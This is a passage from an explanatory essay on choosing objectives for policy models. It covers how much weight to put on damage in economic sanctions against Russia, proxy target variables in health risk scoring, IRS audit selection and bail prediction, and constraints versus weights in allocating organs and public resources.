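You can check the gas tariff by hand. Say the importer spends $100 on gas and raises the tariff just enough to lower the seller's price by 1%. The importer gains the $1 that the seller loses on the gas it still sells. But with an inverse elasticity of 0.5, the seller also exports 2% less, or about $2 worth of gas. Domestic buyers valued each dollar's worth at 1 + t dollars, so losing that gas costs the importer a net 2t dollars. A self-interested government raises the tariff until 2t = 1, or 50%. A government with λ = −1 also counts the seller's lost dollar as a gain, so it keeps raising the tariff until 2t = 2, or 100%.

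In this example the gas tariff is two and a half times the oil tariff, however harsh the sanctions are. The sanctioning country's own demand for gas does not appear in the formula. Sturm concludes that, for a given λ, a government need not spare goods that its people find hard to replace, such as natural gas.

That conclusion depends on treating the country as a single household that gets all the tariff revenue back. In practice, people with gas boilers pay the higher price, and the government may spend the revenue on someone else. Sturm acknowledges that Europeans argue fiercely about who bears the cost of energy sanctions. His theorem still holds with many households if the government can compensate each of them with lump-sum payments, but governments find it hard to do this accurately. Otherwise, the government needs another set of weights for its own citizens.

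Sturm and de Souza's group also disagree about embargoes, although they start from the same objective. In Sturm's leading case, banning an import completely is never efficient unless the sanctioning country stops trading altogether. De Souza and colleagues find that the best policy at $0.70 is an energy embargo, with a tariff on other Russian goods. Sturm's result relies on constant supply elasticities and can fail if domestic buyers stop buying a good above some price. The abstract of the published version, *A theory of economic sanctions as terms-of-trade manipulation* (2024), drops the contrast between imports and exports that led to the result. De Souza and colleagues allow Russia to sell elsewhere, and in their model a government that puts a high weight on damage targets whatever Russia exports most. Two governments could therefore agree on the objective and the weight and still disagree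 about whether to ban Russian oil.

### A menu for ministers

The theorem covers every point on the efficient frontier, from the mildest sanctions to the harshest. Sturm points out that his lessons therefore don't require a view on how severe sanctions should be. Economists can list the efficient packages and leave ministers to choose among them. They can also rule out inefficient ones. In the example above, a government that taxed oil more heavily than gas could do the same damage to Russia with less economic loss to itself by changing its tax rates, so people who want harsh sanctions and people who want mild ones could both reject its policy.

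However, Sturm compares sanctions packages only by their effects on the economic welfare of the sanctioning country and the target. He takes this objective as given and explicitly leaves its ethical and geopolitical foundations to others. Of the aims that governments have for sanctions, punishment fits these measures best. An official who wants to keep microchips out of Russian missiles would measure something else, and might find that a package on Sturm's frontier wastes money. Sturm also models the target as a single household, so a dollar counts the same whether a general or a pensioner loses it. His objective treats harm to civilians as a benefit, whereas some people would count it against a package or set a limit on it.

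In a footnote, Sturm suggests treating a country's leaders and its citizens as two countries, each with its own λ. Suppose the leaders own all the gas and the citizens own all the oil. With λ = −1 for leaders and 0 for citizens, the tariffs are 100% on gas and 20% on oil. A government that cared about Russian citizens as much as its own would set their λ to 1 and put no tariff on oil. The ratio between the two tariffs now depends on a political judgement about how to weigh each group's losses, whereas economics alone had seemed to fix it at 2.5.

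As with jobs and repayment in the loan scheme, a weight has no meaning until somebody fixes the units on the menu. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) simulates a break in trade between each pair of 80 economies and measures each side's loss as a share of its own economy. In the median pair, one country inflicts more than four times the loss it bears, and the United States has the advantage over all 79 of its partners. This advantage is closely related to size, mainly because the same dollar loss is a smaller share of a larger economy. If a coalition's economy were ten times the size of Russia's, a loss of 0.1% at home and 1% in Russia would be the same number of dollars, even though Russia's percentage loss would be ten times as large.

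### From damage to behaviour

Most governments that impose sanctions want to do more than make the target poorer. In the usual theory, as described in *International Economic Sanctions*, the sender imposes costs until they exceed the disputed policy's value to the target. If this worked reliably, economic damage would be a good proxy for successful coercion.

In *Economic sanctions as deterrents and constraints*, the political scientist Tyler Kustra shows why it may not be. In Kustra's model, the target government divides its income between consumer goods and the resources it needs for the disputed policy, such as fissile material for a bomb or truncheons for the secret police. Sanctions change its income and the prices it faces, so it divides its income again. Making the resources more expensive reduces the policy, except in very unusual cases. Any other sanction could reduce or increase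 it.

In this example, a regime with an income of 100 spends half on weapons and half on luxuries, and sanctions then double the price of luxuries. The effect on weapons depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily the regime will replace one good with the other. The figures below use a standard utility function that gives both goods equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Spending on weapons before | Spending on weapons after |
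|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 41 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 67 |

The regime is worse off in every row, so a system that maximised damage would count all three as successes, even though the regime bought a third more weapons in the last one.

Kustra applies this to the ban on selling luxury goods to North Korea, which a former State Department official said "can't hurt". Dictators keep power by buying loyalty and repressing opponents. If luxuries become too expensive to hand out, Kim Jong Un may rely more on repression. Sanctions that reduce a government's income can also backfire, because rulers who fear a coup or revolt in an economic crisis may spend more on their police. Kustra cites research on sanctions between 1981 and 2000 that found increases in political imprisonment, torture and extrajudicial killing.

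Kustra proves that sanctions can backfire, but he doesn't estimate the elasticities of any particular government, so his model doesn't show how often they do. Still, very little reallocation is needed to undo the kind of damage that de Souza and colleagues predict. A loss of 3% of national income, the largest in their main results, would cut Russia's military spending by 3% if the military's share of GDP stayed the same. Russia could cancel the cut by raising that share from its 2024 level of 7.1% to 7.3%.

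Sanctions can also work without changing anyone's mind. Kustra's example is al-Qaeda, whose members were willing to die and so had little fear of financial penalties. The United States gave only a few hours' notice before imposing sanctions on the group, since the purpose was to limit its resources. In one large dataset, 34% of sanctions cases began without any threat. When sanctions are meant to limit resources, the target's national income is a poor measure of success.

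The oligarch objective has a similar weakness. *Targeted Sanctions and Redistribution* (Davis, 2019) models a ruler who can tax ordinary people to compensate the elite. Suppose each group earns 100, and the ruler divides the total two to one, so the elite gets 133 and ordinary people get 67. If sanctions then take 20 from the elite, the ruler divides the remaining 180 in the same ratio, leaving 120 and 60. Ordinary people bear a third of the loss, even though the sanctions targeted only the elite. A general sanction that cost the country 20 would have had the same result.

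Davis concludes that targeted sanctions work best against rulers who find it hard to move money between groups. He suggests this is why the restrictions on North Korean exports since 2016 have hurt the elite, as many other North Koreans earn their living in informal markets that the state struggles to tax. His evidence is mostly press reporting, but his model does show that, before adopting the oligarch objective, a designer would need to know how easily the Russian state can shift the losses to other people.

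A government also cannot count on general hardship to turn people against their leader. Baliga and Sjöström (2023) show in *Optimal Compellence* that citizens will not rise up if they think the leader is defending their interests.

### Threats and bargains

The timing of sanctions can matter more than the damage they do. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026), in *Can sanctions deter wars?*, put sanctions inside a model of the negotiations between Russia and Ukraine before the 2022 invasion. Each country has an opportunity cost of war, C, which is the consumption it would have in peace minus the consumption it would have in war. Each also has private information about what war would cost it, so talks can fail even when a peaceful deal would suit both. The probability of peace is

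((C(Russia) + C(Ukraine)) / η)²

up to a maximum of 1, where η measures how uncertain the private costs are.

Suppose Russia would consume 100 in peace and 96 in war, so its cost of war is 4. A threat of sanctions that take away 3 only if it invades lowers its wartime consumption to 93 and raises the cost of war to 7. If the same sanctions apply whatever Russia does, it consumes 97 in peace and perhaps 93.5 in war, because the sanctions have already reduced the trade that a war would disrupt. The cost of war is then 3.5, so Russia has slightly less reason to avoid war than it would without sanctions.

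These numbers are also invented, but Mayer and colleagues find the same pattern with real trade data. Their model gives a 94% chance of peace in 2021. Threatening in advance to impose the sanctions of 2022 would have raised this to 97.5%, and threatening those of 2024 would have raised it to nearly 100%. Imposing sanctions unconditionally would have slightly lowered the chance of peace. An objective that subtracts Russian income counts the damage from sanctions as a gain whether or not Russia invades. A system that can only choose today's tariffs cannot make a threat, because its decision variable does not let tariffs depend on whether Russia invades.

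The exact probabilities are less reliable than the direction of the effects. Mayer and colleagues chose η so that the chance of war in 1995 would be zero, and they assume that Russia would have believed the threat. A single invasion also can't show whether 6% was a good estimate of the risk. There is some evidence against bargaining models in general. *Talking to the hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) tested several predictions from an earlier bargaining model and found no support for them. Senders and targets seemed to pay very little attention to each other.

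Bargaining by other countries also affects which severities a government can choose. Morgan and Xia (2026), in *Bystander on the Fence*, model a sanctioning coalition that maximises its own welfare subject to a cap on the target's welfare. The cap has a shadow price, which is the welfare the coalition gives up when it tightens the cap by one unit. On a smooth frontier, this shadow price plays the same role as the weight in the other models. A legislature that demands a 1% cut in Russian welfare therefore sets a weight on Russian losses, whether or not anyone calculates it.

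Morgan and Xia add a third player, a bystander that can side with either party or act alone. They apply the model to Russian crude oil, treating India and China together as the bystander. The coalition and Russia both bid for its cooperation, and neither can credibly promise a payment that would leave it worse off than if it acted alone.

Morgan and Xia find that the coalition cannot achieve any cut in Russian welfare between 0.5% and 1.25%, although it can achieve cuts from 1.25% to 1.45%. In the lower range, the coalition does too well by itself to make India and China a convincing offer. In the higher range, it bids for them without intending to win, which forces Russia to pay them more to stay on its side. Those payments cause much of Russia's welfare loss.

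The actual pattern of trade best fits a model in which Russia, India and China cooperate, with a Russian loss of 0.87%. If India and China had acted alone, the coalition could have reached 1.45%. These estimates cover one market and come from a deliberately simple model, so the exact range of unachievable severities is uncertain. But a minister who picks a severity from Sturm's menu may find that the coalition can't achieve it, depending on what India and China do.

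### Deriving the weight

In the models so far, someone simply supplies the weight on damage. Spiro (2023), in *Economic Warfare*, tries to derive it from the aim of winning a war. His country cares about its income and its chance of victory:

(1 − k) · income + k · P(victory)

where k, between 0 and 1, is the importance of winning. Each side spends a fixed share M of its income on its military, and this gives it a fighting capacity F. The chance of victory is

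P = e^F(own) / (e^F(own) + e^F(enemy))

which rises with the gap between the two capacities. If only winning matters (k = 1), the country therefore maximises

M(own) · income(own) − M(enemy) · income(enemy)

Dividing by M(own) gives a weight on enemy income of M(enemy)/M(own). If Russia spends 7.1% of its income on its military and its opponent spends 2%, the opponent should pay up to $3.55 to make Russia a dollar poorer, because the lost dollar takes 7.1 cents from Russia's military and each dollar the opponent gives up takes 2 cents from its own. This $3.55 is more than twice the price at which de Souza and colleagues recommend an embargo on everything.

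This improves on choosing the weight arbitrarily, because it gives a reason for the weight and makes clear when it should change. With Russia's 2021 military share of 3.6%, the same calculation gives $1.80.

Few governments care about nothing but victory, however. For a country that also values its income, Spiro derives an approximate weight, which for two evenly matched sides is

k · M(enemy) / (4(1 − k) + k · M(own))

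With the same military shares, the results are:

| Importance of winning, k | Most the country will pay per dollar of enemy loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.02 |
| 0.9 | $0.15 |
| 0.99 | $1.18 |
| 1 | $3.55 |

The weight k compares income with a probability, so its meaning changes with the units in which the designer measures income. Nobody can look it up in a defence budget. Spiro replaces the problem of valuing damage with that of valuing victory. A cabinet may find victory easier to discuss, but members who all want Russia to lose could still choose different values of k, one leading to a modest tariff and another to a total embargo.

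The weight also depends on the formula for victory. Another standard formula bases the chance of winning on the ratio of the two capacities instead of the difference. If only winning matters, the military shares then cancel out and the weight is the ratio of the two incomes, so an alliance ten times as rich as its enemy would pay $10 per dollar of damage instead of $3.55. Spiro also holds the military shares fixed, whereas in Kustra's model a government under sanctions can change how it divides its money. If it shifts enough to its army, sanctions that make it poorer no longer weaken it militarily.

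*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) applies a similar approach to defence against economic pressure. It considers a country whose rival might threaten a trade crisis to extract concessions, and derives a target for trade that would make the threat useless while restricting trade as little as possible. The calculation uses figures for the political pressure that shortages and lost export markets would create in a crisis. These figures come from the defending country's security assessment, so governments with identical trade but different assessments would derive different targets.

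## Target variables: what is predicted in place of what is wanted

The sanctions models measure damage as lost national income, although a government may care more about missiles or stopping an invasion. Developers who train a system on past records have even fewer choices, because they can use only quantities that somebody wrote down.

The target variable, or label, is the recorded quantity, Y, that developers train a system to predict. The system predicts Y from each person's records, X, and the agency ranks people by the predictions. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one policymakers care about, H. The target variable is a proxy whenever Y differs from H, as it usually does. Inputs can also be proxies, as can measures of success such as the rouble's exchange rate.

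A predicted variable Y can be a poor proxy for the desired outcome H in three ways, and each needs a different remedy. First, the records may be accurate but Y may be the wrong thing to measure, so even a perfect forecast of Y ranks people badly on H. Second, Y may be a reasonable choice, but the records of it are missing or mistaken more often for one group than for another. Third, Y may be only one of several things the decision-maker values, and the system ignores the others.

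### Health costs and health needs

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find candidates. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. The 2019 study *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined one of the largest. Outsiders usually see only the output of such software, but these researchers also had its inputs and knew its target variable.

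The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile of risk forward for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. Although the software did not use race, Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At the same score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia.

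The target variable was each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The score predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year lower than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles that come with poverty, such as transport and the demands of work and childcare, and to strained relations between Black patients and their doctors. Even a perfect forecast of spending would rank a typical Black patient below an equally sick White one.

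Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same records, changing only the target variable. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Target variable | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
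| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group but missed some expensive patients. The study's best-known result, a rise in that share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation, and none of the retrained models came close to 46.5%. In the simulation, the researchers swapped healthier White patients above the 97th percentile for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

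Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

Whether predicting cost was a mistake depends on the programme's purpose. One purpose was to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. But even an insurer that cared only about money might do better to predict avoidable cost, since these programmes save money by preventing emergencies and increase spending on primary care. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. The hospital wants to enrol the patients whom the programme would help most, and it assumes these are the sickest.

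### Which tax errors to look for

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also has to choose a target variable when it decides whom to audit. *Beyond Ads* (Henderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) points out that a tax agency learns what a taxpayer has misreported only by auditing the return. Ordinary audits are a poor guide to other returns, because they cover returns the IRS picked for looking suspicious. For research, the IRS also audits a random sample of returns almost line by line. Two studies used nearly 72,000 of these random audits, from 2010 to 2014, to test what would happen if the IRS changed its target variable.

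*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn et al., 2022) compares two prediction targets, the chance of finding an error and the number of dollars at stake. If δ is the amount by which a taxpayer understates the tax due, a model estimates Pr(δ > $200 | X) for the first target and E[δ | X] for the second. Suppose one taxpayer has a 90% chance of a $500 error and another has a 40% chance of a $50,000 error. The first taxpayer is the better choice for an agency that wants to find errors, but the second is much better for one that wants to recover money, because the expected amounts are $450 and $20,000.

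The researchers used each model to select 0.644% of taxpayers, the average audit rate in those years. The simple model in the table resembles the kind the IRS has historically used. A random forest is a more flexible model that combines many decision trees.

| Target and model | Understated tax found | Audits that find no significant error | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error, simple model | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
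| Chance of an error, random forest | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Dollars, random forest | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

The random forest picked mostly people with lower-middle and middle incomes, and nobody from the top 20%, when its target was the chance of an error. When its target was dollars, it picked more people at higher income levels. More surprisingly, the first two rows show that the random forest is much better than the simple model at finding people who have made errors, but finds half as much money.

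Black and colleagues also tried to correct the random forest in the second row with a fairness constraint. When they required it to select the same share of people with errors at every income level, the tax found fell to $0.69 billion. Changing the target moved audits towards high earners and more than tripled the tax found.

However, nearly a quarter of the audits chosen using the dollar target would fall on people who had made no significant error, and an audit can take a lot of time and cause a lot of worry. An official who minds this more than lost revenue could reasonably prefer to predict the chance of an error instead.

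The result also depends on whether the agency is limited by the number of audits, as in the table, or by money. When Black and colleagues instead fixed the IRS's budget at $125 million, ranking people by expected dollars found less ($2.2 billion) than ranking them by the chance of an error ($3.7 billion), because large cases are expensive to audit and used up the budget. Ranking people by expected dollars per dollar of audit cost raised the total to $21.1 billion, but nearly all of those audits fell on people with low incomes, whom the IRS can check cheaply by post. An audit in the highest tenth of incomes can cost 41 times as much as the cheapest kind.

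### Which money counts

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied how the choice of target affects racial disparities in audits. The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers for the 2014 tax year. Much of the gap was among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which tops up the incomes of low- and moderate-income workers.

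The IRS's main programme for auditing people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) targets credits they were not entitled to. It could instead target all unpaid tax, including tax on hidden business income. Elzayn and colleagues simulated both targets, keeping the overall audit rate for EITC claimants at 1.45%. They first assumed perfect knowledge of each return, which no agency has, and then used predictions.

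| How the IRS selects EITC claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Overclaimed credits, perfect knowledge | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| All unpaid tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| All unpaid tax, perfect knowledge | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The change of target reverses the gap. An overclaimed credit can't exceed the maximum credit, but hidden income has no upper limit. The largest underpayments therefore come from people who report low incomes because they leave out most of their business income, and these people are disproportionately non-Black. Overclaimed credits often involve a child the taxpayer had no right to claim. The random audits found such errors on 26.6% of Black claimants' returns and 16.3% of other claimants' returns. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that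 marriage rates are part of the reason. Black Americans are less likely to be married, and the rules do not let people claim an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support the child.

Elzayn and colleagues also found no evidence that the racial gap comes from choosing to predict the chance of underpayment rather than the dollar amount. That choice shifts audits between income groups. Audits shift between races when the target changes from wrongly claimed credits to all unpaid tax, so an agency could settle one of these questions carefully and still overlook the other.

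Looking for all unpaid tax would cost more. The IRS spends an average of $369.70 to audit an EITC claimant with substantial business income and $23.09 to audit any other claimant. If the IRS audited the same share of claimants, changing the target would make EITC audits cost about ten times as much, although the additional tax found would far exceed the additional cost. In the short term, the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants.

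### Uneven records

The choice of target does not explain the whole racial gap in audit rates. If the IRS knew exactly who had overclaimed credits and audited the worst cases, the gap would be 1.08 percentage points. If it relied on predictions instead, the gap would be 1.75 points. The actual gap in 2014 was 1.96 points.

Some of the difference probably comes from missing records. The IRS uses birth certificates to help check whether a taxpayer can claim a child. Elzayn and colleagues found that the certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers were much more likely to lack information about the father. If a father is not on the certificate, the IRS will find it harder to confirm that the child is his.

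The IRS believes that missing Social Security numbers for parents probably raised the relative audit rate for Black taxpayers, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the agency. The IRS has since filled in many of the numbers, especially for mothers, with help from the Social Security Administration. Many fathers' numbers are still missing, and the gaps remain larger for Black and Hispanic fathers than for White fathers.

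Here the faulty proxy is an input, but the recorded outcome of an audit can also be wrong more often for some groups than for others. The IRS conducts most EITC audits by mail and generally disallows the credit if the taxpayer does not reply. Black and colleagues cite research in which up to 75% of these audits went against the taxpayer because of a missing reply, an inadequate reply or undelivered mail. But taxpayers who do not reply may still be entitled to the credit, and Elzayn and colleagues note that failing to reply is more common among Black taxpayers.

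To see what this does to a target variable, let q be the share of claimants in a group who are not entitled to the credit, and let n be the share of entitled claimants who do not reply. If the audits catch everyone who is not entitled, the recorded error rate is

q + (1 − q)n

Suppose that q is 20% in two groups, but n is 10% in one and 30% in the other. The recorded error rates are then 28% and 44%. If the IRS trained a system on these records, the system would direct more audits to the second group, although the two groups are equally honest. More records of the same kind would only make the estimates of 28% and 44% more precise.

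GAO's *Tax Enforcement* recommended that the IRS separately examine how often its audits find nothing wrong, excluding cases that taxpayers lost by not replying. The share of audits that find nothing wrong is one of four objectives behind the audit plan for these credits, according to Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias*. In January 2025, the IRS said it would include three versions of this rate in its June 2025 review.

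Police records can have the same fault. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that the crime police measure in each group partly reflects how closely they watch that group.

### What the IRS has changed

In September 2023 the IRS (2023) told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that its own work had confirmed the general findings on race. It promised to substantially reduce audits by mail of refundable credits, and it changed how its scoring uses information about where children live. The reduction alone should narrow the overall racial gap in audit rates, because Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but received 43% of EITC audits, according to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates*.

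The IRS also designed two pilots. One uses machine learning to find people who are not eligible for the credits they claim, so it keeps the old target and aims to predict it more accurately. The other, which began in August 2024, looks for false business expenses on returns that claim these credits, and so moves towards the target that Elzayn and colleagues favoured. Neither had produced results when TIGTA reported on them in May 2025.

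TIGTA mainly criticized the IRS for setting no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap. IRS managers replied that they wanted to select taxpayers solely on their risk of noncompliance. That does not settle the target, because "risk" could mean the chance of any error, the value of overclaimed credits or the total tax unpaid, and each would lead the IRS to audit different people. The agency agreed to define measures of success and to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

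The IRS is under pressure to keep looking for overclaimed credits. A 2019 law aims to bring improper payments below 10% for four refundable credits. Accounting Today's *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* reports that the overall rate rose from 21.9% in fiscal year 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, or about $28.1 billion. An official who has to reduce that figure has good reason to target overclaimed credits, even if looking for all unpaid tax would find more money. An advisory subcommittee concluded, in a letter published by the Treasury Department (2024), that outside demands to crack down on overpayments had influenced how IRS staff set their audit algorithms.

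### Bail and the aims a label omits

Jailing people before trial prevents some crime, which judges should care about, but they may care about other things as well. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) asked whether an algorithm that predicts crime could decide better than judges which defendants to release.

The researchers first had to deal with missing outcomes, since nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if free. They relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose later conduct is on record, and use the algorithm to remove the 10 with the highest predicted risk. They then compare crime among the remaining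 80 with crime among the 80 the strict judge released.

In one simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people than the judges did, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

Kleinberg and colleagues worried that this comparison might be unfair to the judges, who may value things that the target variable omits. Suppose a judge can release only one of two defendants. The first has a 20% chance of committing a crime and looks after three children. The second has a 15% chance and no dependants. The algorithm would release the second. If the judge releases the first because she thinks keeping the family together is worth the extra 5 percentage points of risk, the comparison would count her decision as a mistake.

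To address this worry, the study checked some of the other outcomes judges might care about. In the simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve its gains while also reducing racial disparities. These results rule out two of the most likely explanations for the judges' choices, but not aims that courts don't record, such as concern for a defendant's children.

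Whether judges should pursue such aims is also debatable. Some courts explicitly limit judges to considering the risk that a defendant will fail to appear or commit a new crime. In those courts, a judge who releases someone for the children's sake is not following the rules, and the narrow target matches the law more closely than her decision does.

Later research gives another reason not to assume that judges depart from the predictions for good reasons. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used the near-random assignment of judges to estimate the average risk of misconduct among Black and white defendants in New York City. They attributed two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates to the judges' decisions rather than to differences in risk. They found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, which means judging individuals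 partly by the average for their group. Inferring the omitted aims from judges' past decisions would therefore pick up their biases too.

Judges who now see algorithmic recommendations often override them. Whether this generally makes their decisions better or worse is still an open question.

### When a better label exists

Obermeyer and colleagues argue that biased labels are fixable, and they have good evidence. They contacted the company that made the health software, which repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed that Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores, an excess of 48,772 conditions. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. They kept the sample, the inputs and the training method, and the excess fell by 84%, to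 7,758 conditions.

The bias in the health case came from one choice, which the developers could change once they knew about it. This result counts against using the case to argue that governments should avoid predictive software. But the repair was possible because the hospital already had records of its patients' diagnoses and test results. It also required a new judgement about how to weight health against cost in the combined index, as in the loan scheme with jobs and repayment.

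Sometimes an agency can collect a better label. The IRS knows how much tax people leave unpaid only because it audits some of them at random and in detail. These audits take so much work that they made up only about 2% of all audits for 2014, but without them nobody could have compared the targets. Where records are uneven, changing the label may not help until someone fills the gaps, as the IRS is trying to do with fathers' Social Security numbers. If a label omits an aim, developers can add a second label for it, provided that somebody records the data and somebody else decides how much the aim should count.

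Some aims have no label to collect. A child-welfare agency has no record of abuse that nobody noticed, and no government has a list of the invasions its sanctions deterred. Random assignment can help researchers estimate what would have happened to a group of defendants, but governments don't assign sanctions at random.

A contested aim presents a different problem, because people can label the same case differently. Suppose a foreign ministry wanted software to predict which sanctions will succeed, and used the 115 cases in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* as training data. The book counts 40 of them as successes, while Pape counts five. If the ministry trained one model on each set of verdicts, it couldn't choose between them by comparing their accuracy, because it would first have to decide whose verdicts to test them against.

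## Constraints, priority orders and cut-offs

Officials who don't want to say how much one aim is worth in terms of another can use a constraint, a strict priority order or a cut-off instead of a weight. Suppose a ministry has 100 places on a training scheme and wants some to go to rural applicants. A bonus for each rural applicant would be a weight. A constraint would require that at least 30 places go to rural applicants. Under a strict priority order, the system would place every rural applicant before considering anyone from a city. With a cut-off, it would admit only applicants who live more than 50 kilometres from a city.

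Constraints, priority orders and cut-offs contain no explicit exchange rate between objectives, so people who would never agree on a weight may still agree on one of these. But the tradeoff remains, and simple arithmetic often shows how large it is.

### What a reserved place costs

Say that each place produces 5 units of benefit in the city and 3 in the country. Without any reservation, all 100 places go to the city and the total is 500. If the ministry reserves 30 places for the country, the total is

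70 × 5 + 30 × 3 = 440

The reservation lowers the total by 60 units, or 2 for each reserved place. This 2 is the reservation's shadow price, the amount the total would fall if one more place were reserved. The limit of 100 places has a shadow price of 5, because cutting the scheme to 99 places would lower the total by 5 units. The country's 30 places are protected, so the lost place would come from the city.

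In this example, no weight can replace the constraint. If the ministry replaces the reservation with a bonus for each country place, every place goes to the city when the bonus is less than 2 and to the country when it is more than 2. At exactly 2, every split scores 500, so the system has no basis for choosing 70 and 30 over any other split.

Constraints and weights also respond differently when circumstances change. If the benefit of a country place falls from 3 to 1, the ministry still reserves 30 places, but each now means giving up 4 units of benefit, an increase nobody has voted for. With a weight, the benefit the ministry is willing to give up for a country place would stay the same, and the number of country places could change. If the benefit of a country place rises to 6, the shadow price of the reservation is zero, because the system would choose the country anyway.

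Laufer and colleagues call constraints that guarantee an ethical or social standard "values-driven" and note that designers often express fairness this way. Such constraints can greatly reduce a system's performance on its main objective. The fairness constraint that Black and colleagues put on their tax-audit model cut the tax it found by more than three-quarters.

A constraint can set back an aim that the objective leaves out. In *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, Okada (2026) models regions that combine their transplant waiting lists. Pooling wastes fewer organs, but a policy that treats all patients equally can take so many organs from regions with plenty of donors that those regions would do better alone. Suppose two regions with equally long lists perform 50 and 30 transplants separately, and could perform 90 together. Equal treatment gives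 each region 45, so the first has a reason to leave. A constraint that guarantees it 50 leaves 40 for the second. The total is still 90, so the constraint's shadow price in transplants is zero, but patients in the second region now have a worse chance of a transplant than patients in the first.

### Rights and scarcity

Some people object to weighing rights against benefits at all. In their view, a right rules out certain options, however much good those options would do. A surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting the organs. Almost everyone thinks this would be wrong, even if it saved ten. Giving the visitor's life a very large weight would not capture this view, because enough patients would still outweigh it. A constraint fits the view better. Its shadow price in lives could still be calculated, but people who hold this view would not treat the answer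 as a reason to relax it.

The usual reply is that scarcity forces tradeoffs. More than 109,000 Americans are waiting for an organ and about 12 die every day, according to NPR's *Are you an organ donor?* (2026). If each of them had a right to an organ, and a designer wrote every right as a constraint, the software would find no solution because no decision could satisfy them all.

The objection works best for rights against being harmed, while the reply works best for rights to receive something. A hospital can avoid killing any of its visitors, but it can't give a heart to every patient who needs one. A system that allocates organs therefore needs constraints on how it obtains them and a different rule for deciding who gets them.

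Even a right against being harmed requires judgement when the facts are uncertain. A designer can write "never take organs from a living patient" as a constraint, but somebody still has to decide how certain doctors must be that the patient is dead. NPR reports that hospitals have wheeled patients into operating rooms for organ removal while they were still alive. In November 2025, the Board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant system, discussed draft rules that would require staff to reassess a potential donor's neurological condition every 12 hours and again within two hours before the withdrawal of life support (OPTN, 2025). More tests might prevent more mistakes, but they would take staff time and could delay a donation.

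People also disagree about which rules a right requires. Until November 2026, US transplant teams were not supposed to speak to a patient's family until the family had decided to let the patient die. In August the Board voted to allow earlier conversations, partly to increase donations. Critics called the old rule "a very important bright line" that kept pressure off families. Raymond Lynch, who directs transplantation at the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, said that insisting on it gave "a false sense of security". If the rule was only a means of protecting patients, officials could reasonably replace it with better safeguards. Someone who thinks families have a right to decide without hearing from a transplant team would not accept that replacement.

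### Strict order and fixed shares

Public bodies have to ration many things besides organs. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two simple ways to do this. Officials sort people into categories, for example by risk or need, and have B units to give out, at most one per person. Category i contains nᵢ people.

Under strict order, the system serves everyone in the first category before moving to the second. If the units run out partway through a category, everyone in it has an equal chance. Where Nᵢ is the number of people in higher categories, a person's chance is

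(B − Nᵢ) / nᵢ

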